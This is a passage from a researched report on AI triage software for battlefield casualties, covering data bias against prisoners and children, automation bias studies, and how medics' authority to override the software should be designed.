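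The host countries' soldiers are the nearest substitute, but their injuries also differ from those of Americans. Gunshots caused 32.3 per cent of their injuries in the 2019 analysis, compared with 15.5 per cent for US personnel and 35.6 per cent for humanitarian patients. The training data for a model based mainly on Americans would contain a larger share of blast injuries and a smaller share of bullet wounds than these other groups have.

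The registry's handbook, the Joint Trauma System's *DoD Trauma Registry Data Dictionary* (2018), warns that its patients are not a random sample. The registry omits many people who died before reaching a hospital, as well as civilians excluded by its eligibility rules. A "no" in the treatment records may mean only that nobody recorded the treatment. Staff may not know what happened to a patient, particularly a local one, because data collection stops when the patient leaves the military hospital. If C goes home and dies of an infection a week later, the registry may count C as a survivor. A model trained on such records would overestimate local patients' survival, and a test on the same records would not reveal the error.

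A similar problem affects the definition of bleeding. APPRAISE-HRI's developers counted patients as bleeding only if they had a documented bleeding injury and had received blood. This definition works where everyone who needs blood gets it. But if some bleeding prisoners had needed blood and not received it, they would count as not bleeding, and the app would be scored as correct when it failed to flag them.

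Other sources could fill some of these gaps. *Epidemiology of Trauma Patients from the Mosul Offensive, 2016–2017* analysed 932 combatants and 793 civilians treated at a hospital in Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan. Such records might help compare fighters with civilians, but only eight of these patients died in hospital, far too few to test a mortality model. *Predicting surgical resource consumption and in-hospital mortality in resource-scarce conflict settings* used data from Red Cross hospitals in Peshawar and Goma, which treated both combatants and local people with weapon injuries. Staff did not ask patients whether they were combatants. This is good practice for impartial care, but it means that nobody can use those records to compare errors between soldiers and civilians.

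Lagazzi and colleagues studied both military and civilian patients, but their slides do not give separate results for the two groups. They used cross-validation, repeatedly training the model on four fifths of the patients and testing it on the remaining fifth. All the patients came from the same surgical teams' records, so these tests do not show how the model would perform in another war.

### When unequal error works like bias

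There is some reason to expect that a model trained mostly on adults would overestimate how long a wounded child can wait for treatment. *Effects of armed conflict on child health and development*, a systematic review, cites a study of 7,505 children in US military hospitals in Iraq and Afghanistan. In that study, injured children died more often than the adults in the comparison groups, and children under eight died more often than older ones.

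If the model estimates C's chance of surviving a delay at 0.50 instead of 0.40, the child's estimated gain falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and D, whose estimated gain is 0.30, moves ahead.

| | Estimated gain for C | Order | Expected survivors with two surgical places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 0.35 | B, C, D, A | 3.12 |
| Chance after a delay set 0.10 too high | 0.25 | B, D, C, A | 3.07 |

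Giving the army's own soldiers an explicit weight of 1.2 produced exactly the same order and the same loss. Swapping the casualties' labels would not reveal this error, so researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with what happened to real children.

The error changes the gain only if it affects the two estimates by different amounts. If the model overestimated both of C's chances by 0.10, its estimates would be 0.85 and 0.50 instead of 0.75 and 0.40. The gain would still be 0.35, and C would stay second. A model can therefore be badly calibrated for children and still rank them correctly.

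Good average calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. An army might have 50 surgical places for 100 wounded soldiers and 100 wounded prisoners. In each group, surgery would raise the chance of survival by 0.50 for half the patients and by 0.10 for the other half. The soldiers wear monitors, so the software can tell which of them would gain more. It has almost no data on the prisoners, so it gives each of them the group's average, 0.30. Its estimates are right on average for both groups, but all 50 places go to soldiers, and the 50 prisoners who would benefit just as much get none. A fair draw among the 100 people with the larger gain would save the same number of lives, about 25, but roughly half of those lives would be prisoners'. An army that checked only total survival would therefore miss the problem.

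### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for the prisoners in that example is to measure them better. Attaching a spare monitor to B may help more than any change to the software, although it uses equipment and takes a minute. If there are no spares, designers could make the software rank everyone using only the readings available for every casualty. That would assess soldiers and prisoners on the same basis, but it would discard information that could save some of the soldiers.

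Designers could also build separate models for different groups. Doing this by age is medically sound, since a six-year-old's normal heart rate differs from an adult's. But each model would then have fewer patients in its training data. Even the largest military registry had only 91 children aged four to six who had needed a massive transfusion and had usable vital signs.

A separate model for enemy soldiers would be harder to defend, because using it would require identifying the casualty's side, and its training data could make the effects of past neglect look like medical facts. It would be better to enter the medical differences themselves, such as time since injury, type of wound and whether the casualty wore armour, which a medic can record for anyone.

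Retraining on more varied data can help, but not always enough. Biesboer and colleagues retrained an earlier version of their app because it had performed poorly for older adults, patients from ethnic minorities and those with penetrating injuries. After retraining, undertriage was 8.4 per cent for people aged 65 or over and 7.7 per cent for Black patients, both below the overall rate of 9.1 per cent. For penetrating injuries it was still 31.2 per cent. They had set the app's cutoff by treating a missed emergency as four times as harmful as a false alarm. A separate cutoff for penetrating wounds could reduce the misses further, but surgeons would spend more time on patients who did not need them.

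Sometimes the software should give no answer. An app validated on adults could refuse to score anyone under 18, or anyone whose readings were too incomplete. This is safer than giving a confident number with no evidence behind it, but those left without help would mostly be children and prisoners. A casualty without a score could also end up at the bottom of the list, or off it. The display would need to show C as "not assessed", with an instruction for the medic to examine the child before following the rest of the ranking. That is manageable with four casualties but would take a lot of time with forty.

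Finally, developers could publish error rates for each group. The FDA already requires the label of a device like APPRAISE-HRI to give its performance, with confidence intervals, for all intended populations. Since the intended patients are US service members, the requirement doesn't cover prisoners or local children. An army that expects to treat them would have to ask for those figures itself.

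Researchers would need records on about 100 bleeding prisoners to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, what share of them get a high flag. If 10 per cent of wounded prisoners are bleeding, that means records on about 1,000 wounded prisoners. Few armies will have that many complete records, so allies would probably have to pool theirs. They would also have to record which side each casualty was on. The Red Cross hospitals chose not to ask this, and an intelligence officer might want to see it. Keeping it in a separate audit file, closed to both the ranking software and the intelligence staff, would reduce the risk of misuse. Until such records exist, developers could at least report results separately for the host countries' soldiers, who are already in the American registry in large numbers.

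## What do automation bias and stress do to a medic's judgement?

A wrong ranking harms a casualty only if the medic follows it. Automation bias makes that more likely. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of this bias: errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance.

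Any of these errors could deprive B, the enemy soldier with abdominal bleeding, of the only surgical place. If the software has no readings for B and ranks D first, a medic who sends D to surgery without examining B makes an error of commission. If the software only flags likely bleeding and misses B, a medic who moves on because B has no flag makes an error of omission. APPRAISE-HRI creates ample opportunity for this second error, because it fails to flag many bleeding patients as high risk. If the software correctly ranks B first, a medic who distrusts it may still choose D.

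### Why people accept wrong advice

Checking advice takes effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A medic can check a tourniquet by looking at it, but confirming that B is bleeding into the abdomen may take an ultrasound scan.

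Trust built on past accuracy makes people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users' trust correlated positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations use averages at each level of trust, so they probably exaggerate how well trust predicts a single decision.

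More accurate software can be safer even if medics check it less. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 casualties in 100 and medics accept 30 per cent of its errors, so three casualties suffer. An improved version is wrong about only two, but medics accept 80 per cent of its errors, so on average 1.6 casualties suffer. If the remaining errors mostly concern children and prisoners, those groups suffer most of the harm from the medics' trust in the software.

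Following the software also gives a medic a defence. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), trauma clinicians worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation, especially one that stayed in the patient's record. Kahn and colleagues add that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A medic who wrongly overrides the software has visibly made a choice, but one who makes the same mistake by following it can cite its recommendation.

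The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (7 per cent), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25 per cent. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, but the experts' errors were larger under pressure. Correct advice fixed 29 wrong judgements, so on this question the AI did slightly more harm than good.

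### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points, which would mean an average loss of about 28 points on each case with an error if the other three cases were unaffected.

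The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment on mammograms, in which Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

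A colleague may mislead people just as easily as a program. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A surgeon's bad advice over the radio could therefore mislead a medic too, but a faulty program can repeat its error at every aid station that uses it.

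Watching patients for signs of decline is closer to a medic's work during prolonged care. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern about ten patients from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others, so a fall of that size suggests participants worried more about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones.

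Trauma specialists were much harder to mislead in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems listened to roughly 90-second reports on injured children, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether each child needed blood or brain surgery. In half the cases, the display also gave recommendations, a quarter of them deliberately wrong. Wrong recommendations changed only 2 of the clinicians' 31 correct initial answers. Correct ones changed 15 of 66 wrong initial answers, so clinicians stuck to their mistakes more than three quarters of the time. For a third of the recommendations, clinicians had moved on to the next patient before the advice appeared.

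Under-reliance was therefore the more common problem in this experiment, though the timing of the advice may partly explain it. In 12 decisions, clinicians gave their first answer only after seeing a wrong recommendation, and 6 of those answers were wrong. Twelve decisions are too few to measure the effect of seeing advice first. Overall, the display with recommendations still raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70).

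A research team at the University at Buffalo (2026) found that its language model triaged trauma patients from transcripts of ambulance calls about as accurately as trauma staff did. More than 98 per cent of the words in the transcripts were nonmedical. Seeing the model's output also tripled the odds that staff would correct a wrong decision.

Kahn and colleagues provide the main military evidence. They showed aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, who had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy. The cadets could then change their answer after advice from an AI or a human analyst. A comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education, from nine countries, had done the same task in 2022. After adjustment for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the comparison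 group 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3).

Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including people who already agreed with it, so this figure is poor evidence of under-reliance. A better example is their account of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it.

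### When the benefit outweighs the harm

Experiments with planted errors measure how people respond to wrong advice, but the total harm also depends on how often the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3 per cent). Adopting the AI's error did harm in 12 observations (0.2 per cent), while the odds of a correct diagnosis more than doubled with AI.

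The software helps less, on balance, with a group on which it is often wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss was 9.6. The table applies these effects to software of different accuracy, assuming that users respond the same way however often it is wrong.

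| Share of AI feedback that is correct | Average change, all participants | Average change, students |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +12.5 points | +11.9 points |
| 70% | +7.9 points | +6.2 points |
| 40% | +2.5 points | −0.6 points |
| 20% | −1.2 points | −5.1 points |

A program that was right about 95 per cent of soldiers but only 40 per cent of children would make inexperienced users more accurate with soldiers and slightly less accurate with children. Users could avoid this by trusting the program less for children, but a medic who rarely learns what happened to patients after evacuation has little chance to discover the difference in its accuracy.

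### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Explanations have done little to protect people from wrong advice. In the Ohio State experiment, some participants saw notes on the relevant patient data beside the AI's prediction. They mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when the notes did not support it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the trauma experiment, a display that organised the patient's information without making a recommendation also brought no clear improvement. The odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without support (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98).

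The evidence on confidence displays is mixed. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when testing was described as still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. However, the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label was unrelated to whether a given answer was correct. The cadets' response shows that they noticed the label, and an impressive label on a poor system might have misled them.

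A stricter approach is to withhold advice when the software is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. In triage, a medic could wrongly take a blank space beside B's name as a sign that B is not seriously hurt.

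It is hard to tell how much training in the use of AI helps. The physicians in Pakistan made errors despite their 20-hour course, but there was no untrained group to show whether they would have made more without it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but they differ from the public in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of that teaching.

Training in triage itself may be just as useful, because a medic who can sort casualties well can compare the software's output with their own independent judgement. Slides from the 2026 MHSRS describe a course for a mostly enlisted group, of whom 30.5 per cent had deployed to combat. Accuracy on 15 written triage scenarios rose by 33.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 30.4 to 37.2). The researchers tested people before and after the course, so some of the gain may come from practice with the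 test.

### Triage by tired and frightened people

Medics also make many mistakes without software. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* found that first responders in simulated mass-casualty incidents put 83.6 per cent of casualties in the right category, rating 12.6 per cent too urgent and 3.7 per cent not urgent enough. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports 75.4 per cent accuracy among staff in a hospital exercise and cites earlier results of 63.3 and 70.0 per cent. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* puts the error rate in ordinary emergency departments at 14.5 to 33 per cent.

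*Triage in Action* (2025) reports that responders in military mass-casualty events often abandon the formal triage system for simpler, quicker and clearer methods. A fair test of the software would compare it with this improvised triage, since medics may not actually use the official protocol.

Lack of sleep seems to affect some tasks much more than others. Passi, Lukander and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress*, tested 45 Finnish conscripts before and after a mock battle inside buildings. Some had slept, while the rest had marched about 30 kilometres overnight. The sleepless group was less alert on a monotonous test of reaction time but mostly kept up on a more stimulating one, and the battle itself changed little. If medics respond in the same way, a tired one may cope when casualties arrive but miss a patient's slow decline on a monitor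 hours later. An alarm would be most useful then, but the medic would be least likely to notice if it failed to sound.

Studies of doctors generally link fatigue to worse performance, but the findings vary in strength. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* cites a fivefold increase in diagnostic failures among sleep-deprived trainees. *A well-rested scalpel* reports that tired surgeons' technical performance fell by 11 to 32 per cent in simulator studies, but only about a third of studies of real operations found more complications. Experienced surgeons may partly compensate for fatigue, but a review cited in *Sleep disturbances and psychological well-being among military medical doctors* concluded that forward surgical teams become ineffective after 48 hours of continuous work.

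Acute stress can also impair calculation. *Too stressed to think?* found that paramedics made more errors calculating drug doses after stressful events. Software may relieve some of this stress. In the randomised trial *Impact of a Mobile App on Paramedics’ Perceived and Physiologic Stress Response*, paramedics using a drug-preparation app reported 27 per cent less stress while preparing drugs for a child in simulated cardiac arrest. None of these studies separates the effect of noise from other sources of stress, although gunfire and helicopters could easily drown out an alarm or a colleague's report.

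Fatigue might also make people less impartial. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* cites a shooting simulation in which tired participants showed racial bias, reacting faster to armed Black suspects. Shooting suspects is very different from treating patients, but the result is a good reason to test whether exhausted medics favour their comrades more than rested medics do.

### From the hospital to the battlefield

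The most dramatic civilian results probably overstate how often experts follow bad advice in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it gave experts a task from their own field, and among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in studies that also did this. Many participants in the other studies were online workers who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the outcome.

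Combat could still make the problem worse. Prigg and colleagues warn that automation bias is riskier where there is little oversight or backup. A second radiologist may catch the first one's mistake, but a medic at the point of injury often works alone. The app that Biesboer and colleagues tested missed emergencies in patients with penetrating injuries at a rate similar to the planted error rates of 25 to 50 per cent, so those rates may not be as unrealistic for a finished product as they look.

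A realistic field exercise in which medics receive some deliberately wrong rankings would settle the matter. Existing projects come close to this but don't do it. *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident* compared 31 paramedics who triaged actors unaided, with an algorithm on smart glasses, or with a doctor on video, but no group received planted errors. DARPA's In the Moment trials measured whether medics would delegate decisions, not whether they would catch a mistake.

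Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), the British team developing the ATRACT drone, name over-reliance as a risk in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* and plan user trials with simulated casualties. The Defense Health Agency's *WRAIR West evaluates combat medic performance under stress* (2026) describes a September 2025 exercise that recorded medics' heart rate, perceived stress and workload. It reports no results, but such measurements could show whether the medics under the greatest strain are the ones who stop checking the software.

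### Is the medic the weaker part?

Some evidence suggests that a human check makes the result worse. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians who used it therefore missed most of the benefit it could have given them. Newer models are considerably stronger, so ignoring correct advice may now do more harm.

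Experience does not guarantee protection against this. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a gain of 42.6 points among emergency specialists in subtle cases of air around the lung, an injury that C or D might have. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o's urgency ratings matched those of physicians for 76.1 per cent of children, compared with 53.1 per cent for nurses' ratings. Grok 3's ratings matched for only 47.0 per cent, so the choice of model mattered greatly.

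These comparisons favour the software in one respect, because someone had already collected the facts of each case. On a battlefield, those facts come from the exhausted medic or from a sensor that may have slipped. For an adult soldier with a full set of readings, a well-tested program may well rank more reliably than someone who has been awake for 40 hours. It has no such advantage with B, who has no monitor, or with C if its developers tested it only on adults. Even a tired medic can see that B is pale and sweating, but the program cannot take this into account unless it receives those observations.

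## How should a medic's authority to override advice be designed?

A medic who sees that casualty B is pale and sweating can override the software by rejecting, changing or stopping what it recommends. The same authority lets an exhausted medic reject a correct ranking. Whether this authority benefits casualties overall depends on how often each happens.

Take a choice between two casualties. The software is right with probability a, the medic catches a share c of its errors, and the medic wrongly rejects a share f of its correct advice. Together, they are right with probability:

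a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the medic catches half of its errors. If the medic also rejects 10 per cent of its correct advice, the final decisions are right 86 per cent of the time (0.81 + 0.05), so always following the software would be better. If the medic rejects only 3 per cent of the correct advice, the final decisions are right about 92 per cent of the time. The two approaches break even when the medic rejects about 5.6 per cent of the correct advice (0.05 ÷ 0.9).

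Overriding therefore helps only if c ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, the medic must be more than nine times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice.

| Software alone is right | Break-even ratio c ÷ f | Result if c = 0.5 and f = 0.03 | Result if c = 0.5 and f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 78% | 74% |
| 75% | 3 | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 92% | 86% |
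| 98% | 49 | 96% | 89% |

A good design helps medics tell wrong advice from correct advice. If the software is right more than half the time, a medic who rejects its advice at random will make triage decisions less accurate. Simply urging medics to be sceptical could do the same, if it raised the rates at which they reject wrong and correct advice by equal amounts.

The formula assumes that every mistake loses the same number of expected survivors, but the losses differ. If the software wrongly gives A the surgical place, a medic who gives it to B instead adds 0.48 expected survivors. A medic who wrongly replaces B with C loses only 0.15. With these values, the break-even value of f rises from 0.056 to about 0.18. Overrides therefore help most when the software makes a gross error. The formula also assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, but four casualties can be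 ranked in 24 ways.

Doctors given very poor advice can sometimes make much better decisions than the advice would have produced. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 American critical-care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In hospital records, the software's treatment choices had looked better overall than those of the original doctors, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. In the experiment, a physician who always followed the software's single recommendation would have chosen the best treatment in 31.8 per cent of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for those without advice, though this difference could be due to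 chance.

When the advice was poor, many of these physicians chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and this often worked. A triage app could allow this kind of adjustment by letting the medic move one casualty up the list without discarding the rest. Less directive advice did not help. Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid chose the best treatment 42.9 per cent of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. However, they typically took 106 seconds per case, and a medic under fire may not have that long.

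### Before or after the medic's own judgement

There is only weak evidence that medics judge more accurately if they must commit to a judgement before seeing the software's, though this is an obvious safeguard. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 70 American physicians. Their average diagnostic scores were 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when the physician went first and 85 per cent when the AI did. The difference between the last two was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

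*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found similar accuracy whether specialists received advice during their own reasoning or after it.

A medic who gives a judgement first can also bias the AI's advice. Everett's team had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on them anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. APPRAISE-HRI avoids the problem because it uses only heart rate and blood pressure, but an app that uses a medic's spoken report could repeat the medic's mistake.

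These were written cases, and those in Everett's trial took more than ten minutes each. A medic at the point of injury usually sees the casualty before any advice appears, so a workable compromise is for the medic to record a provisional category with one press during the examination. The software would use the medic's observations, such as pale skin, to produce its own ranking before it received the medic's category. The display could then highlight disagreements. This would take a few seconds per casualty, and an army should drop the step if trials show that the delay does more harm than the extra check prevents.

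### Defaults, reasons and buttons

The default determines what happens if the medic does nothing. A draft law published in Utah in November 2026 offers a useful test, although it concerns civilian care and is still open for comment. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, or confirming only that the system ran does not count. The draft also excludes arrangements in which the output takes effect unless the clinician stops it, and reviews by a clinician with too many outputs to review, too little time or too little information.

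A medic with forty casualties to assess in ten minutes would have 15 seconds for each. If the software sent its ranking to the evacuation crew unless the medic objected, it would fail the Utah test on at least one ground and probably two. But requiring the medic to confirm every ranking could leave B waiting while the medic ties a tourniquet on someone else. The army could separate the decision to request a vehicle from the decision about who boards it. The software could request a vehicle immediately, with its list marked "not reviewed", and the medic could change who boards until the vehicle leaves.

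Requiring a written reason for every override makes it quicker to follow the advice. This might prevent some careless overrides, but it would also discourage a medic who can see that something is wrong and has no hand free to type. The override should take effect immediately, and the medic should explain it later, perhaps in a short voice note after evacuation. An explanation is still worth having because a medic might move casualty D above casualty B to correct a faulty reading or to favour a comrade, and Article 12 permits only the first.

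Medics must be able to use the override control with gloves on and in the dark. A raised button that they can find by touch is safer than a small icon on a bright screen, which might also reveal their position. Voice commands are a useful alternative, except when there is loud noise, such as from a helicopter landing nearby. One press should reject the recommendation, and another should undo an accidental rejection. The change must also reach everyone using the triage list, or the evacuation crew may still load the wrong person. An army could test this cheaply by having gloved medics perform a set of overrides in a dark room and counting the errors.

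### Showing uncertainty

Filling gaps in the data can make a system more useful but its mistakes harder to spot. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that entered the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition for systems that assess casualties from a distance. Separate programs looked for signs such as bleeding or closed eyes. A Bayesian network, a model that links signs by probability, then inferred what the sensors had missed. Three emergency medicine experts supplied its rules, such as that a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding.

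| | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct answers | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 75 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 46% | 56% |

The network almost quadrupled the number of correct answers, but it also produced 45 more wrong ones. For severe bleeding, 7 of its 19 answers were wrong. The separate programs gave no confidence levels, so the network treated each of their labels as certain, and any confidence figure calculated from those labels could be too high.

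A medic would benefit from seeing which findings the system measured and which it inferred, such as "bleeding: inferred from leg wound". The medic could then check the inferred findings, which a score such as "73 per cent confident" wouldn't identify. If the estimated gains for C and D are 0.35 and 0.30 and either could easily be wrong by 0.10, the display should show that they are too close to rank, so the medic knows that another examination could change the order. An army would also need a rule for breaking any ties that remain, such as drawing lots, so that medics don't always choose their own side.

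### Logs and protection from reprisal

Counting overrides reveals very little about whether they help. Imagine two teams that each receive 200 recommendations, of which 180 are correct.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | Total overrides | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 28 | 86% |
| Team 2 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 180 | 28 | 94% |

Both teams override 14 per cent of the advice, but only Team 2 improves on the software. The teams can be distinguished only if the log records both accepted and rejected advice, what the medic could see at the time, and what later happened to the casualty. Still, nobody can observe how a patient would have fared in a different place in the queue, so experienced clinicians would have to review a sample of cases without knowing who made each decision. McVay and colleagues found that medics preferred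 to delegate to software with priorities like their own, so a low override rate may only mean that the medic and the software share a bias.

Medics may stop overriding if they expect punishment for it. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would require health employers to let professionals override software "in a timely manner" when they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise them for doing so. The bill would also restrict sharing override data that identifies an individual, except for legal proceedings. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would review how the employer used the software. The bill's definition of an employer includes government but does not mention the armed forces.

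California came closer to enacting similar protection. Its AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against health workers whether they overrode the technology or complied with it, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). California's approach is better in this respect, because the federal bill's employment protection covers only overriding. If an army protected only one choice, medics would have a reason to make that choice whatever they thought of the advice.

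### Who may overrule the medic?

A senior medic may know that another surgical team is available or that blood has run out, which can justify changing casualties' priority. But each additional person who can intervene may also introduce errors. If the first medic and the software are together right 92 per cent of the time, the senior medic must be about 12 times as likely to reject their wrong decisions as their correct ones for overruling to prevent more errors than it causes. That is hard for someone looking at the same readings from several kilometres away. The senior medic should therefore have to hear what the medic beside the casualty has seen before overruling, unless the delay would be dangerous.

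A non-medical commander may close a road, hold back a vehicle or order everyone to leave, which affects whether anyone can receive care. But the commander should not be able to move D above B on the medical list, because the law protects medics from orders of that kind. The simplest safeguard is a commander's screen that shows the numbers and locations needed for transport but cannot change the ranking.

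### The ATRACT drone

The British ATRACT project (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) tried to build human control into a triage system from the start. Edge Hill University led it, with Loughborough, Brighton and Portsmouth. The University of Brighton puts its public funding at over £850,000. It ran from April 2023 to April 2026, according to Edge Hill University's *ATRACT* project page.

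*ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a drone finds and films people on the ground while chest-strap sensors measure their heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. The readings go by radio to a base station. Software matches each person in the video to the correct sensor, combines the two sources and classifies the injury as low, mild or severe. The medic receives this assessment and decides whom to treat first.

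The researchers could not film wounded soldiers, so they asked healthy school cadets to act out six behaviours. Four represented injury (an injured arm, an injured head, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two did not (crawling and running). The cadets' vital signs were normal, so a generative model altered some to resemble those of intensive-care patients. It matched arm injuries to bleeding, head injuries to brain injury and collapses to cardiac arrest.

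The best versions identified the behaviour correctly in 85.7 per cent of cases. Video alone reached 71.4 per cent and the four sensor readings alone 57.1 per cent. Nearly all the published scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a tiny test set. If it contained seven clips, 85.7 per cent means six correct answers, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to almost 100 per cent. One version mistook the arm injury for a collapse, and another mistook the head injury for an arm injury.

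Ahmad and colleagues also produced images showing which parts of the picture influenced the software. For head injuries, one version focused on a hand raised to the head. This is a sensible clue in a film of cadets acting, but an unconscious soldier will not be holding his head. The tests measured whether the software could recognise acted behaviour, so they provide no evidence yet that it can rank real casualties. The researchers consider the system currently limited for battlefield use.

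Lee and colleagues' plans for human authority are more developed. They cap the drone at autonomy level 3, so it supports decisions without taking them over, and they reserve decisions about triage categories, treatment and evacuation priorities for qualified personnel. The medic must be able to explain decisions based on the drone's recommendations. Lee and colleagues expect later generations to be more autonomous, perhaps fully, but do not plan to deploy this version.

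*ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, by Lee, Kenning and colleagues, turns these aims into tasks for the developers. A short form records whether the team has dealt with each issue, and a longer one documents how. Medics must be able to reject or override the drone's information, and the system must record its recommendations and the data behind them. The checklist specifies that a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. It calls for usability tests but does not mention gloves or darkness. It also leaves open whether a commander may overrule the medic.

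One item lets people challenge the drone's information by repeating the triage process. This would help if a casualty had moved or deteriorated. But if B's chest strap has slipped, a second assessment with the same sensor will probably repeat the error. A useful appeal needs new evidence, such as a closer camera angle or a report from someone beside B.

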